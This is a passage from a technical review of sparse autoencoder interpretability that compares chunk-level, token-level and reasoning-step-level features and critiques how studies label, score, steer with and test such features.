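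This works only if the model processes the two chunks separately, so that any similarity between their averages has to come from what the texts have in common. If the model processed them as one text, attention would bring information about the first chunk, including its wording, into the hidden states of the second, and the averages would be similar partly for that reason.

Theoretical work on topic models supports the idea. *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models* (2020) shows that learning to tell whether two half-documents come from the same document yields a representation from which a linear model can recover information about the document's topics. *Understanding The Robustness of Self-supervised Learning Through Topic Modeling* (2022) proves a similar result for predicting hidden words from the rest of a document. Predicting one word is enough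 to recover the expected topic proportions, and predicting two also gives their variance.

However, both results assume that documents come from a topic model such as LDA, in which two halves of a document share only their topics. As with a Temporal SAE, Cross-Chunk's training also encourages it to keep anything else that neighbouring chunks of real text share, such as language or formatting. The Pile contains source code and scientific papers as well as ordinary prose, so the easiest thing to predict about a neighbour may often be its document type.

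### How much carries over to the next chunk

The researchers trained an ordinary dense network, with no limit on active features, to predict one chunk's average from the other's. It explained 68 per cent of the variance, and Joint-Chunk explained 67 per cent with its sparse features. Joint-Chunk also explained 93 per cent of the variance in the averages of the chunks it encoded.

When $\alpha$ was raised from 0.25 to 1.5, prediction of the neighbour fell very slightly, to 66 per cent, and reconstruction of the chunk itself fell to 90 per cent. At 0.25, the SAE had apparently already found nearly everything about the neighbour that one can predict in this way.

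These figures are good evidence about the language model, because nobody trained Qwen to give neighbouring chunks similar averages. Similarities shared by all texts don't inflate the figures, since they measure only improvement over a constant guess. But the figures don't show how much of the predictable part is topic, or whether it goes beyond vocabulary, because two chunks about volcanoes will both contain words for eruptions and lava. Predicting the neighbour's average from the first chunk's word counts instead would show how much the hidden states add.

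### A census of 1,000 features

The researchers drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary, whereas most comparisons of feature labels rely on a few chosen examples. For each feature, they gave a language model judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ten strongly activating texts, each from a different document. They withheld the activity values and the name of the method.

A feature counted as high-level if one concept or function explained at least six of the ten texts and no surface rule alone could explain the pattern. Surface rules included fixed phrases, punctuation, named entities, boilerplate and programming syntax. Features with no clear pattern counted as failures.

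In Mean-Chunk, 34.8 per cent of the features passed, compared with 17.2 per cent in BatchTopK. The sampling error in each figure is only two or three percentage points. Joint-Chunk reached 29.5 to 34.4 per cent at the three higher values of $\alpha$. The Temporal SAE did no better than BatchTopK, but its contrastive term applies to only a fifth of its features, and the census has no separate figure for those.

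About two thirds of the Mean-Chunk features still fail, though they aren't necessarily word detectors. A feature for passages about Napoleon could describe a passage well and still fail, because the rules treat named entities as surface patterns. Other features may have no pattern at all. The paper gives only the share that passed, so we can't tell how many features failed for each reason.

The features that pass also need a control. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top examples for random directions in BERT showed patterns as clear as those for real neurons, because similar texts lie close together. Averaging over chunks probably groups texts by subject even more strongly, since it removes much of the detail of single words. The ten chunks furthest along almost any direction might therefore share a topic. Running the same census on random directions, once for chunk averages and once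 for single tokens, would show how much of the increase comes from the features.

The judge's reliability also matters. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model accepted 286 of 723 candidate features as valid, while three psychologists accepted 138. Both accepted 103 of the same features, so the model found most of those the psychologists accepted, but the psychologists rejected nearly two thirds of the model's choices.

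Other checks were more favourable. In *C²R* (2026), human annotators and GPT-5-mini made the same prediction about a feature's activity 97.3 per cent of the time, though the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people judged whether each of 40 features passed, and each person agreed with an automated system on more than 90 per cent of them. Replacing one judge model with another in that study left 87.1 per cent of decisions unchanged on one score and 80.4 per cent on the other.

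Predicting activity from a finished label is easier than deciding whether ten texts share a concept, so the psychologists' task is closer to the census. *Beyond Token Scale* reports no human check of its own. A lenient judge would raise the figures for every dictionary, so the 34.8 per cent share is less certain than the finding that Mean-Chunk has more high-level features than BatchTopK. But if the judge is mainly too quick to accept texts on similar subjects, the leniency would favour the chunk-level SAEs.

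### Matching passages that share few words

In the retrieval test, the researchers used an SAE's features to match a query chunk with another chunk from the same document, among 749 candidates of equal length. They ranked the candidates by the cosine similarity of their features to the query's and counted how often the right one came in the top five, which would happen less than 1 per cent of the time by chance. The query and the right chunk could share at most a tenth of their combined vocabulary.

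Cross-Chunk succeeded in 77.0 per cent of cases, while the Temporal SAE, the better token-level method, succeeded in 64.1 per cent. In one example, two chunks about volcanic activity shared no content words.

The limit on shared words is less strict than it sounds if the test mixes chunk lengths, as training did. A 32-token chunk might have 22 different words, and a 512-token chunk might have about 220. Even if the long chunk contained every word of the short one, the overlap would be only a tenth, so the pair would be allowed. Results for pairs of equal length would settle this.

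Retrieval is also very similar to Cross-Chunk's training task, since both depend on what chunks from the same document have in common. The test used new documents, so the features do generalise, but a model trained on such a similar task should be expected to outperform one that wasn't.

The two methods also describe chunks differently. Token-level SAEs select features at every token and then average the activities, whereas chunk-level SAEs average the hidden states and select features once. Selecting features first is reasonable for token-level SAEs, because Der and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE reconstructs averages badly. But the averaged features of a long chunk will include many for common words and punctuation, which make unrelated texts look alike. Search engines usually give common words less weight for the same reason, and doing this for common features might close part of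 the gap.

The researchers tested classification on scientific papers from eight fields, such as economics and physics. A simple classifier trained on Cross-Chunk features assigned 82.9 per cent of papers from 2023 or later to the right field, the best result of the five methods. Another test, which needs no trained classifier, finds the ten papers with features most similar to a given paper's and counts how many belong to the same field. A variant predicts a newer paper's field from the fields of the ten most similar older papers.

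| SAE | Similar papers in the same field | Newer papers classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Temporal | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Mean-Chunk | 66.6% | 73.6% |
| Cross-Chunk | 70.6% | 77.4% |

Mean-Chunk is no better than BatchTopK at grouping papers by field, so encoding a larger piece of text didn't by itself make papers from the same field more similar. Predicting the neighbouring chunk did, but only by a few percentage points, and token-level SAEs still did better on economics and mathematics. Mean-Chunk showed no improvement despite having twice as many features that pass as high-level, so a dictionary can evidently contain more recognisable concepts without better representing what texts are about overall.

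### Backtracking without the word "wait"

Ma and colleagues found that many apparent reasoning features respond to inserted cue words. The chunk study tests for the same weakness by removing cue words from passages that contain reasoning and keeping them in passages that don't.

DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 500 passages of about 280 to 420 words for each of five relations: causal mechanisms, planning, backtracking (changing a plan after an obstacle), reasoning from an assumption, and generalising from examples. For each relation, the researchers used 400 passages to choose one feature from every dictionary and kept the other 100 for testing. They set each feature's threshold so that the feature fired on at most 5 per cent of 208 ordinary texts from the Pile.

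DeepSeek then wrote two new versions of every test passage. One keeps the relation but removes the cue words. For example, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes backtracking without using "wait". The other version keeps cue words but removes the relation, as in "Please wait by the entrance".

The Mean-Chunk feature fired on 66 per cent of backtracking passages without cue words, while the features from both token-level SAEs fired on less than 5 per cent. It also rarely fired on passages with cue words but no backtracking. Because this result comes from a single feature, it is stronger evidence than a result from a probe that combines thousands. DeepSeek wrote both sets of passages, which counts against the idea that the feature only recognises DeepSeek's prose.

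On the original passages, though, the Temporal SAE detected the relations most often. Its lead seems to depend heavily on cue words. The researchers averaged the share of cue-free passages a feature detects and the share of cue-only passages it correctly rejects. A detector that always fires or never fires scores 50 per cent on this measure. The Temporal SAE scored 25.9 per cent across the five relations, so its features fired far more often on cue words without reasoning than on reasoning without cue words. BatchTopK scored 46.6 per cent. Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2 and 64.0 per cent at its three higher values of $\alpha$, which is better than that baseline but much less striking than the figure for backtracking.

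The choice of cue words makes the test harder for the token-level SAEs. According to an appendix, the cue-only passages had to contain words that had strongly activated the chosen BatchTopK and Temporal features, and the cue-free passages had to omit such words. The researchers did not look for the words or phrases that most strongly activate the chunk-level features. They defend the design by arguing that people searching for reasoning need to find passages without the usual cues. That is a fair reason to run the test, but the comparison would be more even if each method were tested with the words that most strongly activate its own features.

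The results also depend on how passages are scored. A token-level feature's score was its highest activity at any token, so one "wait" could trigger it, while a chunk-level feature's score was its highest activity on any chunk. The researchers also tried averaging the token-level features over chunks of 128 tokens and resetting the thresholds. On backtracking, BatchTopK then rejected 24 percentage points more of the cue-only passages but detected 31 points fewer of the original passages. The Temporal SAE's results changed by no more than five points. Averaging alone therefore made one token-level SAE less sensitive to cue words but didn't make it a good detector. However, the researchers kept the features they had already chosen, and a different feature might have done better after averaging.

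The Mean-Chunk feature may still depend on vocabulary, though on a broader range of words. Stories about changed plans tend to mention failures, obstacles and alternatives, and a feature could add up many such clues without representing the link between an obstacle and a new plan. It also only needs to fire on one chunk of a passage, and that chunk might describe just the obstacle. It would be useful to compare the feature with a word-count classifier trained on the same 400 passages, and to test it on passages with the same events in a different order, such as someone who changes a plan and only later meets the obstacle.

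### Steering towards a label

The researchers also steered Qwen with 1,000 features from each dictionary. They added each feature's direction at every token, at several strengths, and generated up to 32 new tokens. A judge then compared the result with unsteered text and rated, from 0 to 100, how far it had moved towards the concept in the feature's label ($C$) and how much of its coherence it had kept ($H$). The score is

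$$s = C\left(0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{H}{100}\right)$$

Unchanged text gets $C = 50$ and $H = 100$, for a score of 50. Each feature's score is its best at any strength. Mean-Chunk had the highest average.

This formula can give a high score to nonsense such as "plants plants plants". An unusable text that is overwhelmingly about the concept scores 70, more than a perfectly readable one with a concept rating of 65. Taking the best of several attempts also raises scores when the judge's ratings vary by chance. Both problems affect all five methods, so they cast more doubt on the size of the scores than on the ranking.

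The labels could affect the ranking. For every SAE, the labelling model received whole 128-token texts and instructions to describe a topic, style or function rather than look for a trigger word. A BatchTopK feature for "wait" might therefore be labelled as being about travel delays. If steering with that feature then made Qwen write "wait" more often, the steering would have worked correctly, but the judge would detect little shift towards travel delays.

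Cross-Chunk has a different disadvantage. Its encoder detects something in one chunk, but the direction used for steering describes what to expect in the neighbouring chunk. Mean-Chunk's direction describes the same text that activated the feature, which may be why the method is better suited to steering.

### Features for steps of reasoning

Chunks of fixed length can end mid-sentence. In written-out reasoning, the step is a more natural unit. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide solutions to mathematics and programming problems into steps at punctuation marks or line breaks and learn one set of features per step.

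Their encoder is a language model that processes the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and then turns its last hidden state into sparse features $\hat{h}_k$. A second language model, the decoder, receives the problem and the earlier steps together with $\hat{h}_k$, and has to write out the current step. For a step of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and context $C_k$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid C_k, \hat{h}_k, t_{<i}) + \lambda \lVert \hat{h}_k \rVert_1$$

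Because the decoder already has the context, the features need to contain only what the step adds. Suppose that in a maths problem Tom has three bags of four apples and eats two of the apples, and an earlier step has calculated 12. For the step "12 − 2 = 10", the features need to store only something like "subtract what he ate", not the apples or the 12. The penalty discourages them from storing anything else. During training, $\lambda$ rises or falls automatically to keep the total activity near a chosen value.

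A step-level SAE leaves out whatever the earlier steps already provide, so the subject of the problem should be largely absent from its features. This makes them nearly the opposite of Cross-Chunk's features, which keep what a passage shares with its neighbour. The topic should likewise be missing from the new part in TFA.

Yang and colleagues built one version from Qwen2.5-0.5B and another from Llama 3.2 1B. They trained small neural networks to predict properties of a step from its features, and compared the results with those from a token-level SAE whose features a transformer combined across each step. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH-500 contains harder ones. A step is "logical" if it follows from the earlier ones, whether or not it is correct.

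| Features | Correct, GSM8K | Correct, MATH-500 | Logical, MATH-500 | Error in step length, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer or average length) | 70.5% | 70.7% | 55.1% | 28.0 |
| Token-level SAE, combined | 74.4% | 86.9% | 67.4% | 25.8 |
| Step-level SAE, Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 2.1 |
| Step-level SAE, Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% | 71.9% | 2.0 |

The step-level features predict a step's length and first word far better than the token-level SAE's features do, as expected, because the decoder has to reproduce the step word for word. The results for logic are more interesting because the loss doesn't include it. The step-level features predict correctness better on the easier problems, but the token-level SAE is slightly ahead on MATH-500.

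The encoder in Yang and colleagues' experiment receives the finished step, so the experiment doesn't support their conclusion that language models at least partly know whether a step is correct before they write it. Training also adapts the encoder to compressing steps, so its features may not exist in the original Qwen or Llama model.

The features aren't very sparse, either. On average, 29 per cent are active at each step in the Qwen version and 16 per cent in the Llama version, compared with about 0.2 per cent in a chunk-level SAE. With so many active, a person could hardly understand a step by reading the features' labels.

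To check that the features omit the context, the researchers decoded a step's features alongside a different problem. Three language models rated how independent the resulting text was of the original context, and the average ratings were all above 4.9 out of 5. But the researchers told the judges to give even incoherent text a high rating if it repeated nothing from that context. The test therefore shows that little of the original context appears in the new text, but it doesn't show that the step's content does.

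The predictions of correctness had some practical use. The researchers sampled 16 solutions to each problem and took a vote that gave more weight to solutions their classifier classified as correct. On three sets of school mathematics problems, this raised accuracy by 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points over a simple majority vote. With larger models and harder problems, the weighted vote was better in two of six comparisons and no different in the others.

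## How much text an explanation should cover

Researchers can choose a turn, a chunk or a reasoning step as the unit of text when they train an SAE. Whoever writes the prompt for automated labelling then decides how much text the labelling model reads, which words to highlight and how long the label may be. These labelling choices can make a topic feature look like a word detector, or the reverse.

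### From examples to one sentence

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023) introduced the method of having one language model write neuron labels and another test them. According to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025), this method has since become standard for SAE features too.

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) print the prompts they used to label features. They study diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, but their labelling procedure would work for any model. They cut 5 million tokens of text into windows of 128 tokens. For each feature, they pick the windows around its strongest activity and a few with weaker activity. They bracket the activating words and show the windows to GPT-4o-mini, strongest first. They instruct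 it to look at the bracketed parts and summarise in one sentence what the feature responds to, paying attention to capitals and punctuation.

The prompt mentions features that fire on most words in a sentence containing some concept, but it doesn't mention anything longer than a sentence.

### How a topic gets a word for a label

Suppose a plant-biology feature has activity 3 on every token of a 300-token passage about plants, except on the eight occurrences of "leaf" or "leaves", where it has activity 9. The passage is longer than two windows, so no window shows both where the activity starts and where it stops.

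If the researchers bracket only tokens above half the feature's maximum, the labelling model's input has only "leaf" and "leaves" in brackets. "The word 'leaf'" is then a reasonable label, but it describes only 72 of the 948 units of activity in the passage, or less than 8 per cent. If they bracket every active token, whole windows are in brackets, and the model is more likely to identify the topic.

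Longer windows of text help only if the highlighting changes too. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* uses 1,024 tokens of context for labelling, but the excerpt it prints for a slow feature is typically one clause from a much longer discussion of the same subject.

The choice of examples matters as much as the highlighting. Delisle and Tan give the labelling model up to ten of a feature's strongest examples and five from each quarter of its range of activity. In the invented passage, 292 of the 300 active tokens have activity 3, so most of those additional examples would be on ordinary words such as "the" and "by". Including them would make the model less likely to label the feature "leaf".

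An explanation can also be too broad. The labelling prompt in *Beyond Token Scale* rules out trigger words, so a feature that detects the word "leaf" would probably get a label about plants.

### Judging a token or a whole window

Scoring should catch such errors, but whether it does depends on the unit being scored. Wang and colleagues show a judge the label and a set of windows without brackets, and ask it to list those in which the feature should fire on at least one word. In each of their four printed examples, four windows are active, apparently out of 14. If three of the four active windows for the plant-biology feature contain "leaf", the wrong label gets 13 of 14 windows right, only one fewer than the label "plant biology".

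The any-word rule also lowers the scores of some correct labels. One of the printed features responds to the letter "e". Nearly every English text contains an "e", so the judge selected all 14 windows and scored 0.29. Another label, for single-letter variables in mathematical formulas, scored 0.71, the same score the judge would have got by answering that no window was active.

*Beyond Token Scale* avoids that last problem. Its judge sees four active and four inactive windows, and the score for a feature is

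$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

where $r^+$ is the share of active windows that the judge matches with the label and $r^-$ the share of inactive windows that it rejects. Selecting every window or none gives a score of 0. A label that matches all four active windows but lets in two of the inactive ones scores 0.67.

Delisle and Tan score labels on individual tokens. Each test example is a target token and up to 32 tokens before it, and the label has to separate targets on which the feature is active from targets on which it isn't. They also include harder inactive examples, on which a feature with a similar direction fires instead. For the plant-biology feature, these might be sentences about gardening tools.

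A judge's instructions can further narrow how much text an explanation covers. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tells its judge that context may change the meaning of a highlighted span, but that the evidence has to stay close to the span. It also tells the judge to be strict with vague labels and to give a moderately broad label only 3 out of 5 for specificity.

| Study | Text in each example | Question for the judge | Features that tend to do well |
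|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 128 tokens | Does the feature fire on any word? | Rare words, distinctive topics |
| *Beyond Token Scale* | 128 tokens | Does the window as a whole fit the label? | Topics, styles, genres |
| Delisle and Tan | Target and up to 32 tokens before it | Is the feature active on the target? | Words, steadily active topics |
| *SAEVerbalizer* | Highlighted span in context | Does the label fit the span's meaning here? | Local meanings, grammatical roles |

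The last column is an inference from the set-ups, since none of these studies scored the same labels in all four ways. The difference is clear for a feature that fires only on punctuation in texts about plants. If it fires on 12 tokens of a 300-token passage, the label "plant biology" fits the passage but wrongly predicts that the feature fires on the other 288 tokens. This label would fail token scoring, while "punctuation in texts about plants" would pass. Both would pass window scoring, so that method can't be used to tell which is right. Incomplete labels like this may partly explain why slow features get lower scores.

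### Shorter contexts and similar texts

Labeling the same features from windows of 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens and comparing the results would directly test the effect of window length. Tian and colleagues provide indirect evidence. When they shortened the context, many features stopped firing and had to be discarded.

They collected 15 examples for each feature from sequences of 128 tokens, then cut each example down to the activating token and ten tokens on either side. Only the ten tokens before it can affect the activation, because tokens in these models can't attend to later ones. They kept a feature if at least 90 per cent of its shortened examples still activated it. This excluded 51 per cent of the features they examined in the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 features, and 79 per cent in those with about a million.

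So for many features, at least some activity depends on more than a token and its immediate neighbours. The rise with dictionary size fits the idea that larger dictionaries have room for features that combine a word with a context. But two failures in 15 are enough to exclude a feature, and weak activity can fall below the threshold after a small change. Cutting the text also moves the token close to the beginning, where hidden states may differ for other reasons. Replacing the earlier text with unrelated text of the same length would be a better test, because the token would keep its position.

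The researchers tested whether the remaining features respond to similar texts. They gave GPT-4.1-mini a feature's examples, without a label, and had it write ten new ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. Sensitivity averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in the dictionaries with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million.

High label scores didn't guarantee high sensitivity. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts. Poor-quality texts don't explain this, because human annotators called 79 per cent of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent for further real examples. A label can therefore predict a feature's activity on the test windows but also describe many texts on which the feature doesn't fire.

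When Tian and colleagues also added automated labels to the prompt, the new texts activated the features less often. They think this was because the labels were sometimes too general. Labels can also be too narrow, as in the invented example. The sensitivity results provide little evidence about passage-level features, though, because the researchers had already removed the features that depend most on longer contexts.

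### Tokens, passages or several levels

One view is that explanations should cover single tokens because the model computes a separate hidden state for each token at each layer. A researcher can change one of these states, such as the one at a comma, and see how the next prediction changes. Token-level labels are also easier to refute, because researchers can check them against all 300 tokens in a 300-token passage, but can check a label for the whole passage only once.

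What a model computes at one token can be about a much longer stretch of text. For example, the hidden state at "into" can carry the subject of three earlier paragraphs. In that case, a rule that evidence must lie close to the highlighted word would exclude the correct explanation.

Those who favour passages argue that questions such as why an assistant refused a request, or whether a report is honest, are about a whole response. A list of features for every token doesn't answer them, and the list grows with the response. In the study by Der and colleagues, features learned from whole turns gave fuller descriptions than ordinary features, but ordinary features were better for recognising a particular text.

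A description of a whole passage can be true of the text without being true of the model. Anyone who reads a reply about photosynthesis can say that it is about plants. If an SAE's top features for the reply have plant labels, they may only be detectors for individual words, with their activity added up across the reply. A passage-level explanation has to include something a reader couldn't learn from the passage alone, such as which direction in the model's activations represents the topic and what changes when that direction is removed.

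A third option is to describe a feature at several levels and say which level each claim applies to. The descriptions "fires on punctuation in texts about plants" and "its average over a passage identifies the subject" can both be true of one feature. Each added level requires more tests and creates another chance of finding an appealing pattern by luck, so researchers should choose the levels before they look at the results.

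Explaining both individual tokens and whole passages is the most defensible option, because the two levels answer different questions. Explaining a next-word prediction requires looking at the token, while explaining the character of a whole reply requires looking at the passage. But the two levels have to be connected. If the passage-level claim follows from the token values by a stated rule, such as an average, a reader can check it against the tokens.

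### Whether a feature has meaning alone

All three positions assume that a label can describe one feature by itself. Grindrod examines this assumption using three views from the philosophy of language. In the first, features are the parts of word meanings, so "king" might consist of "royal", "masculine" and "leader". According to atomism, each unit's meaning is independent of what the other units mean. According to holism, a word's meaning depends partly on its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this last view because they place words with similar meanings close together.

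Grindrod doubts that features are the parts of word meanings. The labels he samples, such as roofing materials and video compression standards, are too specific to be building blocks. The largest SAEs he discusses have up to 34 million features, far more than the number of words in a model's vocabulary, so they don't have to break meanings into basic parts. He also discusses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that if colour is part of the meaning of "red", removing it should leave something, but what is left doesn't seem to be a possible meaning. It is just as unclear what "king" would mean with half as much "royal" in it, though Grindrod leaves this problem open.

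Grindrod thinks the usual way of labelling features suggests atomism, because it produces a flat list in which no label refers to any other. He would rather place features in the same network of similarities as words. But a network needs separate nodes, and features are directions in a continuous space, where there is always another direction between any two. His holism therefore depends on features being countable. He argues that they probably are, because one wouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning.

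The example of salt and air conditioning favours Grindrod's argument because the two are unrelated. Biology and chemistry, however, have biochemistry between them. Topics blend into one another more than the names of objects do, so the argument is weakest for passage-level features. Grindrod concedes that some meanings are continuous. One could count only the features in a particular dictionary, but the network would then change with every new dictionary.

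Even a weak form of holism helps with labelling features. A feature whose nearest neighbours respond to "leaf", "leafy" and "foliage" probably detects a word, while one whose neighbours respond to roots, pollen and soil is more likely to be about plants. However, these neighbours have similar directions and are not necessarily active in the same passages.

### A biology textbook as a graph of features

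Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, link features that occur in the same passages. They applied Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features each to the textbook *Concepts of Biology*. As they note, a single sentence can activate thousands of features, many of them for punctuation or general exposition, so they filtered the features before linking them.

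The first stage of the filter compared each feature's activity in the biology book with its activity in textbooks on world history and physical geology, and favoured features concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters. This produced a shortlist of 30,000. In the second stage, a language model examined each feature's label and example sentences, and judged whether the concept was visible in the sentences, belonged to biology and was distinctive.

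A feature counts as present in a sentence if its strongest token exceeds a threshold set for that feature. It counts as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it is present in any sentence there. The link between features $a$ and $b$ has the weight

$$J_{ab} = \frac{C_{ab}}{C_{aa} + C_{bb} - C_{ab}}$$

where $C_{ab}$ is the number of units that contain both and $C_{aa}$ the number that contain $a$. If one feature occurs in 40 sentences, another in 30, and both in 20, the weight is 20/50, or 0.4. The researchers keep only each feature's strongest links.

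They then compared the graph with the book's chapters, assigning each feature to the chapter in which it is most prominent. The table shows the share of total link weight that connects features from the same chapter, and how far apart those features are in the graph compared with features from different chapters.

| Unit in which features occur together | Link weight within chapters | Relative distance within chapters |
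|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 87% | 0.83 |
| Paragraph | 81% | 0.78 |
| Subchapter | 58% | 0.85 |
| Chapter | 23% | 0.98 |

With the same features and the same book, chapters stand out when the links between features come from shared sentences or paragraphs, but almost disappear when the links come from shared chapters. This is probably because a feature counts as present if it activates strongly on a single token, so many features seem to occur together in a text as long as a chapter.

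The researchers also plotted each chapter's activity on the same map of the graph. Chapters on inheritance, biotechnology, hormones and breathing activated different regions. Activity for four subchapters on the respiratory system overlapped, but was strongest in a different place for each.

They didn't use the chapters to arrange the graph, but they acknowledge that chapter statistics enter the filter. A filter that favours features concentrated in a few chapters will tend to produce a graph that divides by chapter. They report no comparison with unfiltered features or with shuffled chapter boundaries. A graph of the book's nouns would also be a useful comparison, because words such as "trachea" and "alveoli" also occur together in the chapter on breathing. Whether a feature counts as present depends on its strongest token, so features that detect single words could produce the whole result.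 As with topic models, the graph can reflect the book's structure even if no single feature represents a chapter.

The links can still correct labels. To describe a link, a language model compares sentences that contain both features with sentences that contain only one. In one case, a feature labelled "yellow" was linked to a feature for national parks, and the sentences they shared were mostly about Yellowstone, a place name rather than the colour the label suggested. This example suggests that a feature's links can help to interpret it, though this feature may simply detect the word "yellow" wherever it appears.

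### What a label should state

A one-sentence label has no room for how much text the researchers examined or which pooling rule they used, so both have to go beside it. A feature that looks like a word detector in a 20-token window may depend on a topic introduced 100 tokens earlier. Without the pooling rule, "active in texts about plants" could mean that the feature is active on most tokens, that its average activation is high, or that it fires at least once.

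Control texts show which alternative explanations the researchers have ruled out. For a feature thought to encode plant biology, the controls should include texts that use "leaf" in other senses and passages about plants that don't mention leaves. *Beyond Token Scale* builds such pairs for reasoning, but the idea applies to any topic.

A label that predicts a feature's activity well may reveal little about what the feature does, so a causal test is also necessary. *From Input to Output* finds that labels predict when features fire most reliably in a model's first layer. But on a separate score for how well the explanation connects a feature's activity with the effects of changing it, the first layer gets 3.94, the same as layer 18 and lower than layer 24, which gets 4.28.

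For an invented feature, the full record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Plant biology |
| Text examined | Windows of 1,000 tokens; the feature usually stops firing when only ten tokens of context remain |
| Pooling rule | Average over the passage; active on about 70 per cent of tokens |
| Control texts | Silent on "leaf through the report"; active in passages on roots that never mention leaves |
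| Causal test | Strengthening it turns a weather report towards plants, in readable and varied sentences |

Without the last row, the record would support claims about what activates the feature but none about how the model uses it.
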